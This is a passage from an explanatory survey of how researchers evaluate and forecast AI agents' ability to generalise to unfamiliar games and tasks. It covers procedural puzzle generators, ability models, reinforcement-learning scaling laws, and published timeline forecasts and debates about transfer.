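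Those results describe models from 2024. "Agentic Large Language Models", from October 2026, still calls some of the games difficult for language models, but it cites the original tests as its evidence, so it does not show that progress has stopped. A forecaster would need scores from current models and details of the harness, because BALROG allows different ways of prompting a model.

### Generators as training material

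A program that can generate puzzles and check answers can also be used to train a model. The model attempts a puzzle, the program checks the answer, and reinforcement learning makes successful answers more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 100 generators for this kind of training, covering algebra, logic, graphs, games and other subjects. Each generator has adjustable difficulty.

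To measure transfer, researchers trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on several tasks from one category and tested it on another task from the same category. Accuracy rose by 11.7 points in algebra, 7.4 in algorithmic tasks and 6.3 in arithmetic, but only 3.3 in games and 2.0 in a category called cognition. Each test had 50 problems, repeated over three training runs, so the smallest gains amount to one or two problems per run.

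Some gains across categories were much larger. The table gives a selection of results for the same model, as percentages of problems solved:

| Trained on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | Algebra | 23.8 | 52.9 |
| Algorithmic tasks | Geometry | 0.8 | 23.2 |
| Games | Algebra | 23.8 | 45.6 |
| Logic | Graphs | 19.8 | 28.9 |
| Logic | Games | 8.4 | 7.6 |
| Algebra | ARC-style puzzles | 6.5 | 4.2 |

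Oddly, training on games raised the algebra score by 21.8 points but raised the score on a game not used in training by only 3.3. The model may have learned something more basic than a puzzle skill, such as working for longer or giving its answer in the format the checker requires. Training rewarded correct formatting. The reported scores count only correct answers, but a checker may mark a right answer wrong if it cannot parse it. A comparison model trained only on formatting would help separate these explanations.

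Gains on problems from outside the collection varied between models. After training on generated algebra, arithmetic and geometry, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct improved from 48.5% to 58.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved only from 45.1% to 46.2%, which could be due to chance. On GSM8K, both gained half a percentage point, less than the standard error. So practice on generated tasks can improve other skills, but how much depends heavily on the model and the test. Leading models are far larger than these two and may gain less from such practice.

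Other researchers have since built similar collections. *TRON* (2026) provides 520 generators of visual problems and lists SynLogic, Enigmata and RLVE among earlier collections of text problems. *Reasoning Core* (2026) trains models to reproduce worked answers to generated tasks instead of rewarding them for their own answers. It also describes earlier work that trains models on generated symbol sequences before they learn from ordinary text.

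Published generators make high scores harder to interpret. A developer may have trained a model on millions of tasks from the generator that a tester later uses, or from a close imitation. The test tasks would still be new, but the score would partly reflect practice on similar tasks. To compare models from different years, a forecaster needs to know how much of this practice each model had.

### DiscoGen

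DiscoGen, Goldie and colleagues' generator of small machine-learning research projects, ends each project with a test on unseen datasets. It creates the code for this test only after the agent has finished, so the agent cannot tailor its algorithm to the test while it works. But many of the datasets are public, and a language model may still have read about methods that work well on them. Goldie and colleagues plan a private version with datasets they have not named publicly.

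About 98% of the roughly 99 billion possible projects come from a single research area, multi-agent reinforcement learning, so the total overstates their variety. This area has so many mainly because it has the most datasets to combine. The median research area has about 60,000 projects. Goldie and colleagues recommend choosing the area first and then a project within it, so that one area does not dominate.

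Three open models attempted a fixed selection of projects. The best, DeepSeek-V3.2, produced working code in 71% of attempts when it had to write one part of an algorithm, but in only 41% when it had to write every part. None of the models consistently beat the standard human-written algorithms. Many failures came from code that worked only on the practice datasets, for example because it assumed images of a particular size. Stronger models were available in 2026, so the results are a poor guide to what the leading ones could do.

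Goldie and colleagues also tested whether practice on more projects transfers better. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite the instructions for a DeepSeek agent 30 times, based on the agent's results. In one version, the agent worked on the same project every time, and in another on 30 different ones. They compared the resulting agents by Elo rating, which chess players use to estimate the chance that one player will beat another.

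Instructions developed on 30 projects were rated 1,067 on new projects from the research areas used for practice, against 965 for those developed on one project, which corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons. In research areas not used for practice, the ratings were 1,024 and 983, or about 56% of comparisons, and their 95% intervals overlap. The benefit of varied practice seems to extend to new areas, but it is smaller and less certain there. On the datasets visible to the agents while they worked, ratings did not improve steadily with more projects, so a researcher who looked only at those would have missed the trend.

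## Ability models and scaling laws

Forecasters rarely have a direct check like DiscoGen's test on unseen datasets, because the tasks they care about are outside the benchmark or the agents do not exist yet. They therefore depend on predictive validity, the extent to which a test score predicts performance elsewhere. Researchers have tried to improve on the plain score with ability models, which predict how an agent will do on other tasks, and scaling laws, which predict how agents will do on the same task after training with more computing power, or compute.

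### Comparing abilities with demands

An agent's average score gives the same prediction for every new task, easy or hard. An ability model rates each task by its demands, estimates the agent's abilities from its successes and failures, and compares the two. The usual comparison is a logistic curve:

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-d)}}$$

Here $a$ is the agent's ability and $d$ is the task's demand, measured on the same scale. An agent succeeds half the time when its ability equals the demand, 73% of the time when its ability is one unit higher, and 95% of the time when its ability is three units higher.

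Many tasks need several abilities at once. If strength in one cannot make up for weakness in another, the model multiplies the probabilities. Suppose agent H has a navigation ability of 3 and a visual ability of 1, while agent J has 1 and 3. Both have to find a reward:

| Task | Navigation demand | Visual demand | Agent H | Agent J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, large reward | 2 | 0 | 53% | 26% |
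| Near, small reward | 0 | 2 | 26% | 53% |
| Very distant, large reward | 3 | 0 | 37% | 11% |

Both agents average 40% on a test with equal numbers of the first two tasks. A forecaster who had only that average would predict 40% for both on the task with the very distant reward, but H is three times as likely as J to succeed on it.

Researchers don't know an agent's abilities in advance, so they look for the abilities that best explain its results. This requires tasks whose features vary independently. If every distant reward were also small, for example, a failure could be due to either poor navigation or poor sight. Kirk and colleagues recommend generators that let researchers control each feature separately, and these are well suited to producing such tasks.

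### Animal-AI

*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) presents such a model for the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which agents looked for a reward in a simulated 3D arena. The model uses the results of 68 entries on 69 tasks. It compares an agent's navigation ability with the distance to the reward and whether the reward starts behind the agent. It compares visual ability with the size of the reward. It also allows for unexplained errors and a preference for left or right.

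To test the model, they fitted it to 80% of the tasks, predicted the results on the rest, and repeated this 15 times with different splits. They scored the predictions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower scores are better, and a constant prediction of 50% scores 0.25. For agents that solved between 20% and 70% of the tasks, the model predicted results better than the agent's average success rate did. Agents that nearly always succeed or nearly always fail have little variation in their results for a model to explain.

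With only 69 tasks, the estimates for each agent are rough. For example, Juohmaru, an entry that solved 54% of the tasks, had an estimated navigation ability of 2.50 on a scale that ends at 5.3, with a standard deviation of 1.08. The held-out tasks were drawn at random from the same set, so the results are evidence of prediction only within a familiar range of tasks.

In a second experiment, the researchers tried to detect object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight. One team made up results for 30 simulated agents with known strengths and weaknesses. Another team had to infer those strengths and weaknesses from the results without knowing the design. It described about 75% of the agents correctly and did especially well with those that had a single weakness, such as trouble with lava.

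Two "fraudster" agents had no object permanence and went to where they had last seen the reward. This strategy works in nearly all the tasks, and the second team concluded that both agents had the ability. As with CoinRun's fixed coin, almost none of the tasks could distinguish the ability from a shortcut. For these two agents, even the plain average predicted success better than the ability model did.

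### Eighteen scales for language models

Burden and colleagues could describe an arena with only a few features, but questions for language models differ in many more ways. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces scales for 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of natural science. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or above". GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time.

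Two of the scales deal with problems that also affect generated puzzles. "Atypicality" measures how unusual a question is, because a model may have memorised the answer to a common one. "Volume" measures how much work a question contains. A ten-disk Tower of Hanoi should therefore score higher on volume than a five-disk one, but not necessarily on reasoning.

For each of 15 language models, Zhou and colleagues trained a small program to predict the model's success on a question from the question's 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that the program gives a higher probability of success to a question the model answered correctly than to one it got wrong. Guessing at random or always predicting the model's average gives 0.5. The table shows averages over the 15 models, weighted towards the stronger ones. Calibration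 error is the typical difference between predicted and actual success rates.

| Questions predicted | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.04 |

A much larger predictor, a Llama model trained on the text of the questions, also reached 0.84 on familiar tasks but fell to 0.79 on new ones. The demand ratings therefore transfer to new tasks somewhat better than what that model learned from the wording.

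Predictions became less accurate on new benchmarks mainly for reasoning models, where AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the 20 benchmarks covering only some combinations of demands and having too few questions that are hard enough for the best models. They expect that training data with better coverage would restore the lost accuracy, but they have not tested this.

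Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of this work, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. The figure seems to be a misreading of GPT-4o's AUROC, which was 0.88 on familiar tasks and 0.85 on new ones. AUROC can differ widely from accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct. OpenAI's o1 answered 84% of the questions correctly, so a program that always predicted success for o1 would be right 84% of the time but have an AUROC of only 0.5.

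### Future models and harder tasks

These predictions concern models that researchers have already tested. The program for GPT-4o learned from thousands of GPT-4o's own answers, and no such answers exist for a future model. Forecasters would first have to extrapolate the future model's abilities and then compare them with the demands of the task.

The top of the scale is the least reliable part for this purpose. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in the version published in *Nature* that very few good questions reach level 5. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) describes a set of 19,535 questions in which no demand reaches level 5 after similar scales are merged. If an agent solves nearly everything in such a set, the results show that its ability is high but not how high. Zhou and colleagues still estimate a number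 by fitting a curve that they force towards zero success at level 20. This assumed point carries half the total weight, so an estimated ability above 5 depends partly on where they put it.

The scales also do not fully cover navigation, so they are a poor fit for mazes and other games that depend on it. They do not cover robots or models that work with images.

Other researchers have begun to apply such models to agents on long tasks. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) trains one on three coding benchmarks and tests it on a fourth, but the test leaves out agents whose language model or harness did not appear in the training data. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) uses results from 497 agents on 5,230 tasks to estimate a task's difficulty from its description, before any agent attempts it. A forecaster could use this method to rate tasks that are too expensive to test, though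 the ratings are based on what was hard for agents between 2023 and 2026.

### Why StarPilot's score rises unevenly

Scaling laws describe how performance changes as developers train with more compute, which ability models do not cover. Researchers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the number of arithmetic steps in training. In language modelling, the error in predicting text falls smoothly as compute grows. It follows a power law, in which each tenfold increase in compute divides the reducible part of the error by the same factor.

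Game scores need not behave like this. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, give the example of StarPilot, the shooter in Procgen. The agent earns 1 point for each enemy it destroys and a bonus of 10 for reaching the end of the level. It needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but only a little more to average 15 or 20. Because of how the designers awarded points, the average score rises quickly in some stretches of training and slowly in others. A forecaster who extended a steep stretch would overestimate later scores.

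### Intrinsic performance

Hilton and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring performance in units of compute. An agent's intrinsic performance is the least compute needed to train a network of any size, from the same family, to the same average return. Suppose reaching an average return of 10 in StarPilot takes at least $10^{16}$ FLOPs. An agent that averages 10 then has an intrinsic performance of $10^{16}$ FLOPs, even if its developers used ten times that much to train a network of the wrong size.

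They trained agents on CoinRun, StarPilot and FruitBot, each on the easy and hard settings, for 200 million steps with three random seeds. The number of parameters ranged from 1/64 of the standard network's to eight times as many. After an initial period, intrinsic performance $I$ closely followed

$$I^{-\beta}=\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N}+\left(\frac{E_c}{E}\right)^{\alpha_E}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $E$ is the number of steps the agent takes in the game. The other symbols are positive constants. The left side falls as the agent gets better, so each term on the right measures something that holds the agent back. If the network is very large, its term almost vanishes and only a lack of practice limits the agent. With unlimited practice, only the size of the network does.

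Training compute is proportional to $N\times E$, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger network and more practice. At the best choice, the two terms keep a fixed ratio, which means that $E$ grows in proportion to $N^{\alpha_N/\alpha_E}$. Substituting this into $C = NE$ gives the best network size for a budget $C$:

$$N\propto C^{\,1/(1+\alpha_N/\alpha_E)}$$

The exponent was 0.54 for StarPilot on the hard setting, so a developer with ten times the compute should use a network about 3.5 times as large and give it about 2.9 times as much practice. Across the three games and both settings, the exponent ranged from 0.40 to 0.65. It was around 0.76 for a one-against-one version of Dota 2, and one careful measurement for language models gave 0.50.

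The method limits what forecasters can predict, because with the best choice of network, an agent's intrinsic performance equals its training compute by definition. Predicting that such an agent with 100 times the compute will have 100 times the intrinsic performance only restates this definition. To predict the agent's score in StarPilot, a forecaster must know which return corresponds to that much compute, and nobody knows this until someone has trained such an agent. Hilton and colleagues acknowledge that without what they call a natural performance metric, they cannot extrapolate to levels of performance that they have not seen.

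Researchers can still use scaling laws to estimate how fast agents would learn with a larger network. In StarPilot, an infinitely wide network would reach the largest tested network's final score in about half as many steps. It would need about 18 million steps to average 20 points, roughly 10,000 times as many as a person playing a slowed-down version. The researchers call this comparison unfair because people can already recognise objects, and learning to do so is much of what makes Procgen difficult.

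### CoinRun's fail-to-success ratio

CoinRun does have a natural metric. Each level is worth 10 points or nothing, so an average return $R$ gives a ratio of failures to successes:

$$F=\frac{10-R}{R}$$

Once this ratio is below 0.5, it falls roughly as a power of compute. In the text of their paper, Hilton and colleagues give an exponent of −0.40 for the easy setting and −0.48 for the hard one. With an exponent of −0.40, cutting the ratio to a tenth takes about 316 times the compute ($10^{1/0.40}$).

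The appendix swaps the two exponents, giving −0.475 for easy and −0.402 for hard. The tenfold cut on the easy setting would then take only about 127 times the compute. The appendix is probably right, because its equations imply that the setting labelled hard needs about 26 times as much compute as the other to bring the ratio down to 0.5, as expected for a harder game. If available compute grew tenfold each year, a forecaster would expect the tenfold cut in 2.5 years using the exponent in the text, or 2.1 years using the one in the appendix.

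The same law looks like a slowdown on a chart of success rates. Cutting the ratio of failures to successes from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the success rate from 91% to 99%. The next tenfold cut requires as large an increase in compute but adds less than 1 percentage point.

### Training returns and uncertain exponents

Hilton and colleagues mention no held-out levels for the three Procgen games, so part of the improvement could come from memorisation unless the agents played new levels throughout training. They also did not vary the number of levels, so a forecaster cannot use their scaling law to estimate how much variety an agent needs to generalise. In a separate experiment with handwritten digits, they measured accuracy on the training images.

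The exponents are uncertain. The researchers trained each network once per seed and measured its performance at different budgets during that run. Accurate measurement can require a separate run for each budget, with its own learning-rate schedule. Some networks also weren't trained long enough to reach the point where their size would have been optimal. Hilton and colleagues therefore warn against conclusions that depend on the precise values.

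### The biological anchors forecast

Precise values matter a great deal in biological anchors, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 framework for forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution. The framework uses the human brain to estimate how many parameters such a system would need. A scaling law then gives the compute needed to train a network of that size, and the forecaster estimates when somebody will be able to afford that compute. The Procgen results came out more than two years later, so they were not an input to the original forecast, but Hilton and colleagues present them as evidence about its assumptions.

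The largest Procgen network that Hilton and colleagues trained had about 10 million parameters. A forecaster extrapolating to a network 10 million times as large would estimate that compute has to grow by a factor of about $10^{10.8}$ if the exponent is 0.65, and $10^{17.5}$ if it is 0.40. The second estimate is about 5 million times the first, although both exponents come from simple games in the same benchmark. Hilton and colleagues think careful measurement might give about 0.5 for every kind of task, but their results do not settle this.

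The amount of training needed to use compute efficiently also varied between tasks for networks of the same size. A network playing Dota 2 needed about 2,000 times as much as one labelling digits. Cotra's framework allows for such differences with an "effective horizon length", which multiplies the amount of training data. It reflects how long an agent waits to learn whether an action was good, and how rare and noisy the rewards are.

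Hilton and colleagues used the experiment with digits to study the effect of waiting for rewards. The agent got each reward immediately, but the training algorithm also credited it to earlier actions, over a horizon that the researchers could adjust. The training needed to reach 99% accuracy was roughly a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the horizon. For example, if the fixed amount is 1 million steps and each step of horizon adds 10,000, lengthening the horizon from 1 to 100 steps only about doubles the training needed, while lengthening it from 100 to 10,000 multiplies it by about 50.

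A forecaster who assumed that compute grows in proportion to horizon length would therefore overestimate the compute needed for tasks with fairly short horizons. But the digits appeared regardless of what the agent did, so it never had to explore. The compute needed could be much higher in environments where any reward is hard to find, such as NetHack.

### A law for generalisation

Soon after DeepMind published its XLand results in 2021, some researchers proposed measuring a different kind of scaling law, which would show how much more compute an agent needs to reach a fixed level of success on unseen tasks as those tasks become more complex. Without such a law, a forecaster cannot tell whether moving from XLand to more complex real tasks would take ten times the compute or a billion times.

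The proposal was to train agents with one algorithm on generated environments while varying the complexity, the size of the network and the amount of practice. As a first guess at complexity, the researchers counted possible policies. With $|A|$ actions, $|S|$ states and $|G|$ games, a policy without memory that always makes the same choice in the same situation is one of

$$|A|^{|S|\times|G|}$$

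With 4 actions, 9 states and 2 games, there are about 69 billion policies. A third game raises this to about $1.8\times10^{16}$. The researchers expected the real difficulty to be far lower than these counts suggest, since a network can treat similar situations alike. The wall-following mouse is an extreme case, because its rule stays the same however many loop-free mazes the generator adds.

The proposal also leaves open how to measure variety. A thousand new mazes may add less variety than one new rule, and a useful law would need to measure both on a common scale. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes three things developers can give an agent: more practice in the same environment, more tasks under the same rules, or more sets of rules. The Procgen scaling laws cover only more practice. AdA's improvement with a larger pool of tasks is evidence about the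 effect of greater variety, but two pool sizes are not enough to fit a law.

Some later work has measured scaling on held-out levels. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) varies the image resolution in all 16 Procgen games from 48 by 48 pixels to 112 by 112 and scores agents on test levels. The most direct successor to Hilton and colleagues' study is *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper by Zheng, Lyle and colleagues. They trained agents on StarPilot and on Craftax, a generated survival game with a dungeon, and reserved 1,024 levels of each for evaluation.

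### Elo ratings as a smoother score

To get a score they could extrapolate, Zheng and colleagues compared every pair of agents on each held-out level, counted the higher return as a win and a tie as half a win, and converted the results into Elo ratings. In StarPilot, the best rating rose by about 241 points for each tenfold increase in compute, so the best agent would beat the best agent trained with a tenth of the compute on about 80% of levels. In Craftax, the increase was 224 points.

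They fitted these trends to budgets from $10^{15}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOPs, then trained larger agents to test them. At $10^{18}$ FLOPs, the predicted win rates were within about 6 percentage points of the actual ones. Average return was much harder to predict, especially in Craftax, where a similar line did not fit even the results at smaller budgets.

At $10^{19}$ FLOPs, both predictions were about 80 points too high. According to the fitted trends, agents with a little under half the compute should have scored as well. In Craftax, the last tenfold increase in compute added about 100 points instead of 224, so the trend may already have been flattening. Even so, the largest agent raised the best published score in Craftax from 20.6% to 54.0%. It took 135 billion steps of practice, compared with 4 billion for the previous record.

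An Elo rating is smoother partly because it counts a win by one point the same as a win by fifty. A steady rise in rating can therefore accompany large or tiny gains in return. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the rating only compares agents with one another. A forecaster might predict that next year's agent will beat this year's on 80% of levels without knowing whether either agent can complete any level.

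Zheng and colleagues also found that, in Craftax, a larger network did better than a smaller one at $10^{14}$ FLOPs, worse at $3\times10^{14}$ and better again at $10^{15}$. They suggest that agents first learn to fight and later learn to enter the dungeon, which is worth more. Agents on the first floor can enter it without fighting, so they stop fighting. The smaller network may then move ahead because it can reuse the capacity it had devoted to fighting and gets more practice for the same compute. The agents' recorded achievements during training fit this explanation.

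A forecaster with data from only that stretch could have concluded that larger networks wasted compute. The cause was a door that the game's designers had left open on one floor. Zheng and colleagues conclude that no single scaling law is likely to hold for every environment.

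## Forecasts about agents playing unfamiliar games

Forecasters who cannot rely on a scaling law can still estimate directly when an agent will be able to play a game it has never seen. People have published such estimates since 2016, many with dates or probabilities. The estimates are hard to compare because some concern new levels of a familiar game, some a new game, and some a new genre. They also differ in how much practice the agent gets and how well it has to play.

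### From Angry Birds to random games on Steam

In 2016 Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked several hundred AI researchers when AI would reach various milestones, and published the answers in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018). The table gives the researchers' median estimate of how many years it would take for AI to have an even chance of reaching each of four game milestones.

| Milestone | Years from 2016 |
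|---|---|
| Play new levels of Angry Birds better than the best human players | 3 |
| Beat human novices at half of the Atari games after 20 minutes of play, with no game-specific knowledge | 6.6 |
| Beat professional game testers at all Atari games, with no game-specific knowledge | 8.8 |
| Play a randomly chosen computer game about as well as a human novice after less than 10 minutes of play | 12.4 |

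In Angry Birds, players catapult birds at towers of blocks, so new levels require only local generalisation. A randomly chosen game could belong to any genre, although the agent may train on other games first. The agent has to play this game only as well as a novice, yet the researchers expected this to take four times as long as beating the best Angry Birds players. They apparently considered novelty and lack of practice a greater obstacle than human expertise.

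In 2020 a member of an online forum similarly asked when an AI would be able to play random games from a large and varied set, such as a representative sample of those on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games. The AI would have to do about as well as a casual player trying each game for the first time, and the games could not have appeared in its training data. The member gave a 38% chance of this happening by the end of 2026 and a median date of 2040.

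The member based this forecast on a general model of AI progress, with little reference to games. The model treated compute as the main driver of progress and assumed that success could come anywhere within the next 18 tenfold increases in compute. Three to five of those increases seemed affordable within five years, which gave a chance of about 20%. The rapid improvement of language models such as GPT-3 raised the estimate. Spending could not keep growing at that rate after about 2026, so much of the remaining probability lay far later. Because the forecast came from a general model of AI progress, using it as evidence for when general AI will arrive would be circular.

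### How forecasters received XLand

Forecasters had mixed reactions in 2021 to DeepMind's XLand agents, which earned some reward in nearly every held-out game. One called the work the "GPT-1 of agent/goal-directed AGI", comparing it to the first of OpenAI's GPT language models. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI with abilities as broad as a person's. This forecaster expected an equivalent of GPT-3 after two more papers and a few more tenfold increases in compute.

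Other readers disagreed about what DeepMind had built. One thought AGI had arrived, though in a very poor form. Another wanted to reserve the term for systems that can also reason abstractly and learn from a single example. A third suggested treating the real world as one more new game, with people setting the rewards.

The comparison with GPT-1 was based on the assumption that further training would widen the agents' abilities. Language models learn from text on almost every subject, so a larger training set can add new subjects, whereas a larger XLand training run mainly adds games with the same physics and gadgets. DeepMind used its language model Gemini for SIMA 2, its later general game player.

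### The 2023 dialogue

In *AI Timelines* (Habryka, 2023), a three-hour written discussion, Oliver Habryka asked three forecasters when AI systems would be able to replace 99% of the fully remote jobs that existed at the time. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave a median of 4 years. Ajeya Cotra, who had developed the biological anchors framework at the funder Open Philanthropy, gave 13 years, and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI gave 40.

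Cotra described a demonstration that might change Erdil's mind. Suppose developers train an AI system to learn new video games by rewarding it for its score in games it has not seen before. The training games are platform games, point-and-click adventures and visual novels. They then give it a first-person shooter, a genre not included in its training, and it becomes decent after about an hour of play. Erdil replied that seeing this in 2025 would probably move him substantially closer to the shorter timelines.

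Erdil gave even odds that compute-based forecasting models like the others' captured most of what mattered. If those models were wrong, he saw no other clear route to AGI and expected a much longer wait. He thought the AI systems of the early 2030s would be very good at some tasks but fail strangely at others, as GPT-4 reportedly did at noughts and crosses. An agent that quickly learned an unfamiliar genre of game would be evidence against such lasting gaps, which were an important reason for his long timelines.

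Cotra noted that people evolved to hunt antelope on the savannah, yet the same kind of brain can run a company. Language models had generalised further than sceptics predicted in 2020, but Cotra saw no comparable transfer in them. Cotra leaned slightly against expecting it within a decade. Without such transfer, a model would have trouble with anything new, and developers would need larger models or more engineering to compensate. If it did appear, Cotra expected to adopt timelines like Kokotajlo's.

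Kokotajlo gave transfer much less weight. Habryka wrote in the introduction that much better transfer would move all three towards shorter timelines, but according to the closing summary, which all three approved, Kokotajlo did not consider transfer a crux. GPT-4 already seemed good at coding, and he expected AI engineers to speed up research even if they learned less flexibly than people.

The three also estimated how their probability of AGI by 2027 would change as an imagined scenario unfolded. The table leaves out some of its stages:

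| Stage | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scenario starts | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Late 2024: a popular general-purpose AI agent | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| Early 2025: a better model also plays some video games decently on the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| Late 2025: millions treat the AI as a co-worker | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| Early 2026: the AI does almost all the research at its company | 95% | 87% | 95% |

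The video game stage raised Erdil's estimate by only 3 percentage points, although he had said the shooter demonstration would change his view substantially. The scenario did not specify how developers had trained the model. Cotra pointed out that someone with Erdil's views should care a great deal about this, because the model might have practised on very similar games. Erdil therefore gave much more weight to success in a new genre than to success at a new game of a familiar kind, which he gave little.

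### Automating research without human-like transfer

Cotra considered transfer important but thought AI could transform research without it. She expected AI engineers to resemble grizzly bears, which are born with an instinct for catching salmon. Developers would train a system directly on coding and machine learning until it excelled at them. The system might still learn slowly in unfamiliar settings, but that would matter less if it was doing the job it had trained for. It could also draw on the human knowledge in its training data and keep written notes on what it learned.

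Kokotajlo also found this the most plausible route. He and Cotra differed mainly over how soon such a system would be useful. He expected it to accelerate research within a few years, while Cotra thought its narrowness would cause many small delays.

Erdil doubted that these systems could do the whole job. He expected them to lose track of long chains of reasoning, fail to fix complex code, or lack good intuitions about which research to pursue. He raised his estimate to 95% in the scenario's last stage because he assumed that the AI could run almost the entire laboratory. If it could automate research but not the laboratory's other tasks, he would raise his estimate only slightly, or not at all. Cotra, by contrast, expected human-like transfer to follow such systems within a few years.

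Researchers including Julian Togelius, who studies AI in games at New York University (NYU), set out an opposing view in 2026. According to *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game*, an article from NYU's Tandon School of Engineering, they argue that an AI that fails at a new video game is unlikely to cope with the unpredictability of the real world. They say AI succeeds at programming because programming is like a game with clear rules, well-defined goals and immediate feedback, and because developers have trained models on it extensively.

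This explanation also supports Cotra's argument. Much of AI research consists of writing code and running experiments with measurable results, so developers can train models on that work too. They would find it harder to train models to choose a research direction, because the feedback is slower and less clear.

Progress in mathematics is further evidence that expert work does not require human-like transfer. In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra reports that AI agents settled more than a dozen open questions within a few months and that formal proof checkers confirmed the results. She also judges AI to be well ahead of her forecasts in mathematics but only a bit ahead in game play. However, mathematics is unusually easy to check, so this is weaker evidence about jobs where nobody can quickly tell whether the work is right.

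### Learning inside real organisations

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks AI will have to learn most other jobs at work. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Cotra and Narayanan, 2025), a conversation in the magazine *Asterisk*, he argues that a system can learn to handle unusual cases, but often only inside real organisations, on real tasks. A travel-booking agent, for example, has to meet actual failures before it can learn from them. He thinks this limits how fast AI can progress, because collecting the experience takes time and customers may not want to take part while the agent still makes mistakes.

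Cotra asked what would happen if a system trained mostly on games, code and simulations then learned real jobs quickly. Narayanan agreed that significant generalisation from games to more open-ended tasks would count strongly against his argument. This is a harder test than the one Cotra had put to Erdil. An agent that moves from platform games to a shooter still gets clear feedback and can start again after a mistake, whereas a booking agent may spend a customer's money on the wrong flight. Narayanan regards the harm errors cause as a separate obstacle, which helps explain why AI tools that write research reports were more useful than ones that shop. Cotra added that outsiders cannot easily test for transfer because they do not know what developers have trained a model on.

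Narayanan's limit is probably weakest inside AI companies, where models can work on real research problems and learn from the results without waiting for outside customers. Kokotajlo argued in 2023 that AI companies would use AI engineers much sooner than the rest of the economy. Narayanan accepts that this could create a gap between the companies and everyone else, but expects the effects outside to remain gradual whatever happens inside. Both views could therefore be right for a while, with AI automating much of its own development before it can take over most other work.

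### A market on one new genre

Manifold's *Will an AI be able to play a type of video game* was a bet based on Cotra's demonstration. Manifold is a prediction site where users trade mainly with play money, and the price of a bet serves as a probability. Users bet on whether an AI would, before 2026, reach human-level performance after an hour in a type of video game it had not seen before. If the result was unclear, the question's creator would ask three people who knew the game and follow the majority.

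The rules required less transfer than Cotra's demonstration did. Her system had to learn to play games by training on other genres. The creator told traders on Manifold that the AI did not need any earlier training on games and that one new type of game would be enough. An AI that could play Civilization but got stuck in StarCraft would count. An AI with an independent 5% chance of success in each of 20 unfamiliar genres would have a 64% chance of succeeding in at least one.

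The market's forecast fell from 39% in April 2025 to 26% in July. The passage of time alone could explain this fall. If traders thought success was equally likely in every month, three months without it would have lowered 39% to about 27%. The fall reflects disappointment only if they had expected the monthly chance to rise as AI improved. The market had only 56 traders in July, so its forecast is weak evidence either way.

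Traders discussed attempts to get Anthropic's model Claude to play Pokémon. One thought others were reading too much into these attempts, since Claude had apparently not been trained on video games and Pokémon was not the easiest genre. In January 2026, just after the deadline, Cotra, who had proposed the demonstration, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she was "pretty sure" AIs could not yet play Pokémon or a similarly difficult game as well as a typical ten-year-old. She had therefore probably not seen anything like the demonstration by the end of 2025. Success in a single easier genre could still have met the market's rules.

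### SIMA and SIMA 2

The best candidate in late 2025 was SIMA 2, the second version of DeepMind's Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent. *One Agent, Many Environments* describes how DeepMind trained the original SIMA to imitate people in seven commercial games and four research environments. The researchers divided recordings of human play into ten-second tasks, each with a written instruction such as "make a pile of rocks to mark this spot". The agent learned to produce the matching key presses and mouse movements.

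SIMA 2 adds Gemini's ability to reason. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that it can act in games it was not trained on, including ASKA and MineDojo, a research version of Minecraft. It can also transfer concepts between games, for instance by applying the concept of mining in one game to harvesting in another. DeepMind describes its performance as significantly closer to a human player's across many tasks.

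This is evidence of transfer to new games, but it falls short of Cotra's demonstration. An agent carrying out an instruction does not have to discover how to win, because the person giving the instruction has already decided what to do next. Google DeepMind (2026) says that it did not design SIMA to maximise a score. Success on separate instructions also does not show whether the agent would improve over an hour of play. Gemini's training data probably included a great deal about Minecraft, so SIMA 2 had information about the game even though it had not acted in MineDojo before.

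Unlike many other game-playing models, SIMA 2 sees only what a player would see on the screen and uses an ordinary keyboard and mouse, without access to the game's code. A low score could therefore reflect slow reactions or clumsy control as much as a failure to understand a new game. Togelius called these conditions "hard mode" in NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, and found the result interesting because earlier attempts to train one system on several games had not succeeded.

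### Randomly selected games by 2028

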